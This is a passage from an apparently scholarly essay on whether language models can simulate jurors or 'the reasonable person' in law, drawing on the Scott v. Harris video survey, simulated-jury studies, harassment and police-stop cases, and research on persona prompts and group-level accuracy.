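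Justice John Paul Stevens watched the same film and thought it supported Harris. Scalia described Harris forcing other cars onto the shoulder, but Stevens thought their drivers had already pulled over because they heard the sirens. By his count, Harris entered the opposite lane no more than five times, always to overtake and never with a car coming towards him. The police also had Harris's number plate and could have arrested him later. Scalia replied that the majority were "happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself", and they put the film on the Court's website.

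### What 1,350 viewers saw

In the autumn of 2007, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the chase video to about 1,350 American adults drawn at random from an online panel (*Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, 2009). Participants first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including Harris's injuries and Scott's knowledge that ramming the car could kill Harris. They then watched about six minutes of footage as if they were jurors and answered five questions.

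Most respondents agreed with the Court. About 75 per cent thought the danger justified Scott in risking Harris's life to end the chase, and 74 per cent blamed Harris more than the police. Opinion was closer on whether the police should have chased him at all, with 45 per cent saying the chase wasn't worth the danger to the public.

Agreement with the Court varied with race, politics and values. Participants rated whether deadly force was justified on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). White participants averaged 4.55 and Black participants 3.51, almost exactly the midpoint, although the sample included only about 80 Black people. Conservatives averaged 4.80 and liberals 4.01. People who valued established hierarchies averaged 4.73, compared with 4.14 for people who valued equality. City dwellers hardly differed from everyone else, and the small gap between men and women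 could be due to chance.

Because such characteristics often go together, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the answers of four imaginary jurors. Ron is a rich, conservative white businessman from Arizona. Bernie is a left-wing white professor in Vermont, and Linda is a liberal Black woman on a modest income in Pennsylvania. Pat is average in every respect. The table totals the predicted answers for people like each juror.

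| View | Ron | Pat | Bernie | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 88% | 75% | 67% |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 47% | 29% |
| The danger justified ramming him | 87% | 78% | 42% | 36% |

The researchers chose Ron, Bernie and Linda to be very different from one another, and few real people match them closely. Together, the characteristics in the statistical model explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in answers about deadly force. Even among people like Linda, more than a third would side with Scott. A simulation in which every Linda sided against Scott would therefore misrepresent the public too, even if it got the overall share of dissent right.

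### Is a minority with a shared outlook unreasonable?

Almost any case will have a few potential jurors who see the facts strangely, and courts could never end a case before trial if all of them counted. Kahan and colleagues accept this, but they distinguish scattered outliers from dissenters whose view of the facts comes from shared experience and identity, such as people who have had bad encounters with the police or know others who have.

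Kahan and colleagues argue that juries do more than find the right answer. If accuracy were the only aim, the law would probably use professionals. A jury also makes the winning side listen to the losing side, which gives the losing side a reason to accept the result as fairly reached. The Court denied Harris's sympathisers that hearing and said that no reasonable person could hold their view. Kahan and colleagues think such rulings make the law less legitimate to the groups concerned. Their survey doesn't test this, because it measured what people saw in the film, not how the ruling affected their respect for the courts.

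Kahan and colleagues attribute the mistake to people's tendency to notice readily when values colour their opponents' view of the facts, but rarely when values colour their own. They recommend a "mental double check". Before ruling that no reasonable juror could disagree, a judge should try to picture the jurors who would. She can end the case if she can imagine only random eccentrics, but if she pictures members of a recognisable group, she should stop and consider whether the ruling would signal to that group that its view doesn't count.

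Scott could still have won on other grounds. The Court might have said the rules for police chases should not vary from jury to jury, or that a verdict for Harris would encourage drivers to flee recklessly. It might also have left the matter to elected officials, whose voters share the roads with the police. Kahan and colleagues don't fully endorse any of these reasons, but a court could rely on any of them without calling a group of citizens unreasonable.

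A lawyer who had worked on the case for Scott defended the Court in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe*, written in response to a draft of the study. He argued that the researchers had asked the wrong questions, because a jury could only have decided whether Harris's driving had endangered lives. If it had, the Court's rule allowed the police to end the chase by force. Viewers mostly agreed with the Court about the danger. The average answer in the draft was 5.06 out of 6 for danger to the public, and the first row of the table shows that a majority agreed even among people like Linda.

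Scalia's opinion supports this reading, since he calls the reasonableness of the force "a pure question of law" in a footnote, once the facts are settled. Kahan and colleagues point out that the Court also weighed who was more to blame, and that Justices Breyer and Ginsburg, who joined the majority, rejected any automatic rule. But the other six Justices were a majority without them. The reply narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it, since the researchers predicted that about 12 per cent of the public and a third of people like Linda would deny that Harris put the public at great risk of death.

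The exchange shows anyone simulating opinion that a court must settle which legal question is being asked before it can measure dissent. Among viewers of the same video, the minority is about an eighth on the danger, about a quarter on the ramming and nearly half on the decision to give chase.

### Twelve jurors and a sharpened model

A judge who asks a model what "the reasonable person" would see in the film is in effect asking what Pat would see. Pat sides with Scott, so even a perfectly accurate answer would leave out Bernie's and Linda's views.

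Suppose that 30 per cent of potential jurors would side with the driver. The chance that a randomly chosen jury of twelve would include none of them is about 1.4 per cent (0.7 to the twelfth power), so nearly 99 juries in 100 would start with at least one person on the driver's side.

Suppose a court simulates the jurors with a tuned model. The formula for preference tuning, with β at 0.1 and equal base odds, turns a 70/30 split among raters into about 99.98 to 0.02. Only about one simulated jury in 400 would include a dissenter, so the judge would conclude that a real jury had nothing to decide.

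The legal test can't be whether a jury would include a dissenter. If only 1 per cent of people disagreed, about 11 per cent of juries would still include one of them, and no court would hold a trial for that reason alone. A dissenter also wouldn't be enough for Harris to win, because federal civil verdicts normally have to be unanimous. If 30 per cent of people supported him, twelve randomly chosen jurors would all start on his side only about once in two million juries. Otherwise, his supporters would have to persuade the other jurors, and a survey taken beforehand can't show whether they would succeed.

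Asking a model for percentages should work better here than in a close case. An error of 14 points, Claude Opus 4.6's average in the survey research, could turn 30 per cent dissent into 16 or 44, but the judge would still see from either figure that people disagree. The risk is greater with smaller minorities, because an estimate with the same error could completely miss the 12 per cent who saw no great danger to the public.

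A model might also help a judge do the mental double check by describing who would side with Harris and why, which could be useful to a judge who has never met anyone like Linda. But a model can invent a plausible dissenter for almost any case, so the judge would still need evidence that a substantial number of such people exist.

### How to test models on the film

The 2009 study provides most of what researchers need to test a language model fairly. They could show the model the same film and agreed facts, ask the same five questions, and have it estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer. A good estimate would show about a quarter of the public opposing the use of deadly force. It would also separate firm opinions from weak ones, since 37 per cent of viewers strongly agreed with the ramming and 15 per cent agreed only slightly.

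The researchers could then ask the model about each group and compare the gaps in its answers with the human ones, such as the 1.04 points between Black and white viewers. Education and income would be an especially useful test because they usually rise together, but in the survey higher income went with more support for the police and higher education with less. A model that relied on a simple stereotype of police supporters would probably get one of these wrong. An accurate model should also predict almost no difference between city dwellers and other people.

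If a model can't process video, researchers would need a written summary, which could reflect a judge's conclusion, as Judge Wood's description of the Pepsi commercial did. They could give the model one summary based on Scalia's opinion and another based on Stevens's, and measure how much its estimates change.

A model may have learned the results, which the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2009, so researchers should repeat the test with new footage and register the model's predictions in advance. A new test would also address the possibility that opinions about the police have changed since 2007. For a court, the most important result would be how often the model reports almost no dissent when a fifth or more of the public disagrees.

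### Juries made of models

Recent experiments with simulated juries show how models behave when researchers ask them to disagree, though none used the Scott film. Arbel suggests that people who can't afford a mock jury could get rough feedback from a simulated one. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) reports that some lawyers already do this, and introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented American criminal cases.

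GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a stereotype likely to attract sympathy from people with certain politics and one who contradicts it. The model playing the juror sees the case with or without a speech in which the defendant appeals to the jury. Twenty models each played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each juror could acquit or convict on one of several charges, which an expert had rated for severity on a scale up to 15. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although 20 models judging every version would have produced 480,000.

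Simulated conservative jurors were harsher than neutral ones, and neutral jurors were harsher than liberals. The speeches had little effect. Depending on the model, 68 to 86 per cent of verdicts stayed the same, and 15 of the 20 models became slightly harsher on average. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. A speech was more likely to help when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics, and this fit had a more consistent effect across models than how emotional or remorseful the speech was.

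In an average JuryBench case, the most common verdict received 64.5 per cent of the decisions, and only three cases were unanimous. These figures combine 20 models, 12 political profiles and two defendants, with and without a speech, so this disagreement doesn't show how much one model's verdicts would vary on one set of facts. Wu also set the temperature to 0.2 where possible, which would reduce that variation.

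Some of the political disagreement may come from the instructions, since each juror's profile included a political leaning that a model could act out. In the Scott survey, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.79 points on a six-point scale, and both averages were on the officer's side of the midpoint. JuryBench can't show whether its split is similarly modest, because its cases are invented and have no real verdicts. Wu instead compares the patterns with published research on juries and reports a human evaluation of some of the cases.

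The JuryBench jurors also decided alone. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) added discussion by recreating the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The most common result was a hung jury. Every run included a recognisable version of the lone dissenter, but the others generally didn't change their votes in response. Only Llama 4 Scout produced a verdict and had several jurors change their minds in turn. Because the comparison is with a screenplay, it can't show how real jurors would have voted. Still, stubborn simulated jurors could mislead a court by preserving disagreements that real people would settle, which is the opposite of a sharpened poll's error. They would also be a poor model of the process Kahan and colleagues value, in which jurors listen to one another and sometimes change their minds.

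In October 2025, the law school at the University of North Carolina held a public mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok judged Henry Justus, a fictional Black 17-year-old accused of robbery. *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, from the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media, reports that a librarian transcribed the testimony live and gave it to the three models, which then deliberated. They acquitted Justus unanimously. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, had based it on a real juvenile case in which he represented the defendant. The judge in that case convicted the defendant, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, according to the UNC School of Law.

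In UNC-Chapel Hill's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025), the law school's interim dean, Andy Hessick, introduces the experiment by listing the faults of human jurors, including bias, mental shortcuts and inattention, and asks what would happen without "that human element". The acquittal is weak evidence on that question, because the human verdict came from a judge who had heard the original evidence, not from a jury that heard the re-enactment. The models' unanimity is weak evidence too. If three people each independently had a 70 per cent chance of acquitting, all three would acquit about a third of the time, and models with correlated errors would do so more often.

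## Harassment and police stops: whose viewpoint the standard takes

The jurors in *Scott v. Harris* could have come from any part of the public. Other legal tests depend on how events looked to someone in one party's position, such as a woman complaining of harassment or a boy being questioned by police. Feminists object that a neutral "reasonable person" standard makes the dominant group's experience the norm, and this objection matters most in these cases.

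### The letter to Kerry Ellison

Kerry Ellison worked in California for the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency. In 1986 Sterling Gray, a colleague she barely knew, began hanging around her desk and asking her out. After she turned him down, he handed her a note saying that he had cried over her, then mailed her a three-page letter about "watching" and "experiencing" her from far away. Ellison was frightened and asked for either herself or Gray to be transferred. The agency moved Gray but agreed to let him return after six months, and Ellison sued.

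American law treats harassment as sex discrimination if it is severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive working environment. In *Ellison v. Brady*, a district judge thought Gray's conduct toward his coworker Ellison was "isolated and genuinely trivial" and ended the case. On appeal in 1991, all three Ninth Circuit judges thought he had ended it too soon, but they split two to one over the test. The majority held that a woman has a claim if a reasonable woman would consider the conduct severe or pervasive enough. A man's claim would depend on the view of a reasonable man.

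The majority believed that a sex-blind standard tends to be male-biased. Women are much more often victims of rape and sexual assault, so a woman who receives such a letter may reasonably worry about what its writer will do next, while a man may see only a clumsy courtship. The judges wrote that Gray, from his own viewpoint, could be seen as a modern Cyrano de Bergerac, the stage hero who woos with words.

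They also worried that a test based on ordinary behaviour would let men go on harassing women wherever harassment was common. Hand had rejected a similar excuse from the owner of the tugs without radios.

The judges had little direct evidence of what women thought about such letters. All three were men, and the majority relied on crime statistics, earlier cases and academic articles. Judge Albert Stephens, dissenting, was surprised that his colleagues saw "no need for evidence on any of these subjects". A simulated panel of women might seem an obvious way to supply that evidence.

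### Objections to a "reasonable woman"

Stephens also thought the new test rested on a doubtful generalisation. He argued that men can understand how a woman would react to such treatment, and that a law meant to protect everyone should use a word such as "person", "victim" or "target". *The Reasonable Woman Standard: Perpetuating Sex Discrimination in the Workplace* (Haag, 1993) was among the academic criticisms. The philosopher Susan Dimock, whom Arbel cites, considers even the "reasonable woman" too general.

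The majority had conceded part of this, acknowledging a broad range of views among women and saying only that many share concerns that men may not. It adopted the viewpoint of a reasonable woman rather than Ellison's own so that employers would not have to accommodate "the rare hyper-sensitive employee". A court must still decide which women's reactions count as reasonable, and a survey of women can't fully settle that.

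The U.S. Supreme Court later used sex-neutral wording. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), it asked whether a reasonable person would find the workplace hostile or abusive. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), in which a man complained of harassment by other men on an oil platform, it referred to a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position, considering all the circumstances. This wording covers male victims without a separate test and lets a court consider the plaintiff's sex where it is relevant. The Ninth Circuit was still using its own wording for women's claims in the early 2000s.

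The choice between "reasonable person" and "reasonable woman" may matter less in practice than the argument suggests. Scholars cite *Reasonable Person versus Reasonable Woman: Does It Matter?* (Shoenfelt, Maue and Nelson, 2002) for the view that it changes judgments little. Even if that is right, men and women may still judge harassment differently. Telling a male juror to think like a reasonable woman may fail to change how he thinks, which suggests that a similar instruction may not work on a language model either.

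Ordinary people disagree about whether the reasonable person should share any of the defendant's traits. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person*, gave 50 Americans eleven invented cases and asked which kind of reasonable person a juror should imagine. On a scale from 0 to 100, support averaged 68 for a generic person and 55 for one who shared a demographic trait with the defendant, such as sex or age. Opinion on the second kind was sharply split, with many ratings close to 0 or 100.

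Support rose with a trait's relevance to the case, by about nine points for each extra point on a seven-point scale rated by other participants. In a story about a woman who shot her violent husband, people thought her sex was far more relevant than her red hair. A court that chose the viewpoint by majority opinion would probably adopt that of the generic person, the figure the judges in *Ellison* distrusted.

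### A boy at school and a man in a parked car

In *J.D.B. v. North Carolina* (2011), police questioned a 13-year-old in a closed room at his school about burglaries without first giving him the Miranda warnings, which include notice of the right to remain silent. Officers must give those warnings before questioning a suspect in custody, and custody depends partly on whether a reasonable person would have felt free to end the questioning and leave. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a child's age counts in that test if the officer knew it or a reasonable officer would have noticed it, because a child may feel compelled to stay when an adult would leave.

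The Court thought judges could take age into account without much difficulty because every judge was once a child. That reasoning doesn't extend to sex or race, since a male judge, for example, has never experienced the workplace as a woman.

The Washington Supreme Court addressed race in *State v. Sum* (2022). One morning in 2019, a sheriff's deputy found Palla Sum, whom court records describe as Asian/Pacific Islander, asleep in a parked car. The deputy woke him, asked who owned the car, and asked for identification. When Sum asked why, the deputy said that the area was known for stolen vehicles and that Sum didn't seem to know whose car he was in. Sum, who had bought the car two weeks earlier, gave a false name, drove off at speed and crashed.

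The legal question was when the deputy seized Sum, meaning when Sum was no longer free to leave or refuse. Two lower courts said the request for identification was not a seizure. The Washington Supreme Court held that it was, because the deputy had also implied that he was investigating a car theft. The deputy had no lawful ground for a seizure at that point, so the prosecution could not use the false name.

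The court held that, under the state's constitution, race and ethnicity are among the circumstances that matter in deciding whether police have seized someone. A seizure occurs if "an objective observer could conclude" that the person was not free to leave, refuse a request or end the encounter. This observer knows that deliberate discrimination, unconscious bias and institutional bias have led to disproportionate police stops and uses of force against people of colour in Washington. The opinion quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor on "the talk", in which Black and brown parents teach their children to keep their hands visible and never talk back, for fear of how an armed officer will react. Someone who grew up with that advice may take an officer's polite question as an order.

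The Seventh and Ninth Circuits have treated race as relevant to whether police seized someone, but the Tenth and Eleventh Circuits have refused to consider it. The Tenth Circuit reasoned that people of colour have no uniform life experience and surely differ in their attitudes to the police. The Washington court agreed that these differences exist but thought they were irrelevant, because the test depends on what an informed observer could conclude, not on how one person or a whole group feels.

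### When the public's answer is the wrong one

Suppose 70 per cent of women but only 20 per cent of men would find a series of letters like Gray's abusive. If half the public are women, a perfect survey would show that only 45 per cent of people find the letters abusive, although most women do. A preference-tuned model would understate the women's view further. By the formula for preference tuning at β = 0.1, it would call the letters abusive in only 12 per cent of its answers, if the base model is equally likely to give either answer.

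Smaller groups have even less influence on the total. If a group makes up a tenth of the public, and 80 per cent of its members would feel unable to leave but only 40 per cent of everyone else would, the total is 44 per cent. The majority view is then that the person was free to go.

Asking about the right group still might not produce the legal answer. Under *Sum*, the test is what the observer *could* conclude, so a well-founded minority view may be enough. The observer must also know about discriminatory policing, and many members of the public and some members of the group may not. A poll of Pacific Islanders would be informative. The court said that statistics can give race more weight in a particular case, but it refused to require the defendant to produce any.

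Women in a trade where crude remarks are routine may have stopped objecting to them. An accurate simulation of those women would show acceptance, and an employer could cite it to defend the remarks they had learned to tolerate. The judges in *Ellison* wrote that Congress had not passed the law to "codify prevailing sexist prejudices". Yet they also said in a footnote that the standard would change as the views of reasonable women changed, and they did not explain what to do if those views reflected resignation.

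### What a persona prompt contains

The proposed remedy is to tell the model whose viewpoint to take. Arbel's sample prompt describes a persona named Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman, then tells the model to answer from her perspective and simulate her "knowledge, value, and beliefs". The description becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it changes how probable each answer is without any retraining.

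For this to work, the model must have learned how people like Mary judge things, and the description must lead it to use that knowledge instead of what others say about them. The listed traits must also be the ones that affect those judgments. In *Ellison*, the judges thought women might read the letter differently because they are more exposed to sexual violence. The description "Hispanic woman, 61" leaves out relevant experiences, such as whether a colleague has ever followed Mary down a corridor.

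A more obvious fault is that the sample description stereotypes Mary. It says that, being married without children, she "may be nurturing in nature" but directs that affection to her partnership, which nobody could know from her marital status. The stereotype is in the prompt before the model responds, and a party who disclosed only "a 61-year-old Hispanic woman" would have left it out.

A large set of personas can also recreate the original problem. The personas in Arbel's contract experiment resembled the national population, with 68 per cent white and 8 per cent Black. That suits a question about consumers in general, but in a case like *Sum*, the average answer would again mostly reflect people who are not in the defendant's position.

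### How closely personas match real groups

As Arbel describes their study, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared a model's answers when imitating a member of a group with the answers of real members and of outsiders pretending to be members. In some cases the model's answers were closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members' answers.

One likely reason is that people seldom mention their race or sex when writing about something else. Phrases like "as a Black man" or "as a woman" therefore appear in only a small and unusual part of what members of those groups write, while outsiders often name a group when describing it. A model told to answer as a woman receiving Gray's letter might produce what people expect such a woman to say.

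The researchers also found "group flattening", in which a model gives stereotypical answers for a minority group and misses the differences between its members. The legal records in *Sum* show how one label can hide such differences. Some combined data show that "Asians" are less likely than others to experience police force. But a report cited in the opinion found that the police were 3.3 times as likely to kill Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders as white people. A persona labelled "Asian/Pacific Islander" would give a model little reason to distinguish these groups.

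SimBench, by Hu and colleagues, measured the problem on a larger scale by comparing five leading models' predictions of the general population's answers with their predictions of particular groups' answers to the same questions. Every model predicted the groups' answers less accurately, with average losses from 1.27 to 4.61 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. The size of the loss depended on how the researchers defined the group.

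| Trait that defined the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religion | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

These losses are modest, especially since the researchers chose questions on which groups differed a lot. The score measures how close the model comes to each group, and a model can do equally well on both sexes without distinguishing between them. The small loss for gender therefore does not show that a model can give a court a reasonable woman's view.

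Suppose 60 per cent of the public, 64 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men call some conduct harassment, and a model predicts 70 per cent for all three. Its error is 10 points for the public, 6 for women and 14 for men. The average error for the two sexes is also 10 points, so the model scores no worse, even though it misses the entire 8-point difference between men and women. A court would need to check the gap between groups directly.

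The breakdown by trait doesn't include race, the trait at issue in *Sum*. Hu and colleagues also didn't test combinations such as young Black men, because too few survey respondents fit each one to give a reliable human figure.

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) reports a more basic failure. The researchers gave three models the sex, decade of birth, education, religion and other details of 100 people from the World Values Survey, then had the models answer 16 questions about gender, politics and religion as each person. On gender and politics, the models chose the person's exact answer 29 to 42 per cent of the time, which the researchers describe as slightly better than chance.

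That figure alone doesn't show a serious fault in the models, because nobody can predict an individual's opinions well from a few demographic facts. A second part of the study is more worrying. For each trait in a profile, the researchers had the models write five claims about the question from the viewpoint of people with that trait, then summarise them before answering. On half the questions, the claims took the same side whatever the trait. When asked whether governments should be allowed to film people in public, for example, the models wrote claims in favour for every group.

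One man born in the 1970s had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. A model answering as him strongly disagreed, and still disagreed after writing a claim in favour of the statement. Yu and colleagues suspect that preference tuning kept the model's answer from changing, though they didn't compare tuned models with untuned ones. They also didn't test reasoning models, so newer systems may do better.

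The result complicates the feminist objection. An assistant trained to reject sexism might side with Ellison even when playing her male colleagues. It would then lack the male bias that worried the Ninth Circuit, but it would still hide the disagreement between men and women. A judge who saw simulated men and women condemn the letter might conclude that the choice of viewpoint made no difference.

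Some evidence supports using personas. Wang and colleagues found that using a name typical of a group made the answers more like those of its members, and that adding randomness reduced flattening. Hu and Collier found in 2024 that personas helped a model express different views on questions that divide people. In Yu's study, writing the claims first made the answers more varied and brought their overall spread closest to the human one in five of nine comparisons. Arbel's personas moved models somewhat closer to lay people on the cost of precautions and on the hidden fee.

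Some of this support is weaker than it looks. Randomness can make simulated women disagree, but not necessarily about the same things as real women. Arbel's gains were in matching the public as a whole, so they don't show that a Black persona answers like Black participants. He also cites a test in which models imitating particular people fooled those people's acquaintances 48.3 per cent of the time, but sounding like someone in conversation doesn't show that a model would judge a police stop as that person would.

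Even without a persona, a model may lean towards some groups. The Duke study compared model and human answers on 25 reasonable amounts and found the models slightly closer to men, white people, older people and graduates, but its human sample was too small to make that result reliable.

### Which safeguards anyone has tried

Arbel proposes several safeguards against the danger to minorities. He says users should compare the answers of minority and majority personas, including personas that combine several identities. Institutions should audit the differences between groups and test the models on situations that tend to bring out stereotypes. They should also check predictions against surveys or feedback from the communities concerned, publish the personas, and keep in contact with real members of those communities. He wants actual consultation when the stakes are high or a decision would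 deeply affect a minority.

His experiments used only part of this programme. He compared answers with and without personas, checked them against published human results, and put his code and data online. But his article reports no results by the personas' race or sex, no audit and no contact with a community. His human benchmarks come from lay people in general and, for the hidden fee, legally trained people, so he could not use them to test whether a persona matched its own group. SimBench and the World Values Survey study compare simulated answers with real survey answers by group, but on general opinions rather than harassment or police stops.

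An audit would need those human answers. Arbel models his audit on disparate impact, the part of American discrimination law that lets workers challenge a neutral-looking practice because it harms one group more than another. A large difference between groups is a warning sign in that setting, but in a simulation of harassment the lack of a difference could be the error, since real men and women may disagree. If simulated women find a letter abusive 15 percentage points more often than simulated men do, an auditor can't tell whether that gap is too wide or too narrow without asking real people.

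Collecting the answers takes effort because ordinary surveys include few members of small groups. A national sample of 1,000 people that is 8 per cent Black would include about 80 Black participants, roughly as many as the *Scott v. Harris* survey had. A percentage based on 80 people has a margin of error of about 11 points. The sample would include even fewer young Black men, so if a court were interested in their views, researchers would have to recruit them specially. The court could then use their real answers, and the simulation would be useful mainly for variations the survey hadn't covered.

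Courts can already hear from communities through briefs filed by groups that aren't parties to the case. In *Sum*, public defenders, the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and a centre for law and equality filed one jointly. Such groups have their own aims and don't speak for everyone they represent. But they can describe experiences that a demographic label leaves out, and the other side can respond to what they say. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing people with simulations could take away marginalised communities' chances to shape decisions that affect them.

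### How a default could become entrenched

Repeated use might make a model's default harder to change. Suppose a judge asks a model whether a reasonable person would find certain messages abusive, gets the answer no, and dismisses the case. Employers' lawyers summarise the ruling, and personnel departments put the summary into their staff training materials. Developers later train new models on those documents. The next judge who asks a similar question gets a firmer no, partly because of the first model's answer.

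This loop is a hypothesis, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose 60 per cent of the text on a subject treats the conduct as acceptable, and raters split the same way. By the formula for preference tuning at β = 0.1, again with equal base odds, a tuned model would call the conduct acceptable about 98 per cent of the time. If text based on the model's answers replaced a tenth of the existing text in each round, then even if nobody changed their mind, the share of text treating the conduct as acceptable would rise to about 64 per cent after one round and about 76 per cent after five.

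A tenth is probably far too high for a subject as widely discussed as sexual harassment. It is more plausible for a narrow question, such as how long an employer may wait before separating two colleagues, where most of the available text may come from a few rulings and advice based on them. Developers could weaken the loop by excluding text that relies on model answers, provided judges and lawyers disclose when they use a model. New surveys, appeals and public criticism would also add text from people who disagree.

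Court rulings could entrench a default even if no developer trained a model on them. Lower courts follow appeal decisions, and employers adjust their rules to what courts allow. If a court accepts a model's rating of certain messages as harmless, managers may stop disciplining people for sending them, and the messages may become more common. A later survey could find that people consider them normal, and the court's mistake would appear to have public support.

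Changing attitudes make this risk greater. Arbel asks whether judgments made in 2025 should depend on a model trained before the #MeToo movement, in which many women publicly described harassment. He suggests avoiding models where attitudes are changing quickly and recording when a model's training data end, though newer models also learn from old text. Researchers could test for entrenchment by giving the same harassment scenarios to successive models and to new samples of women and men. If the models became more tolerant of harassment while the people did not, the researchers could check whether rulings and workplace guidance based on earlier models had entered the training data.
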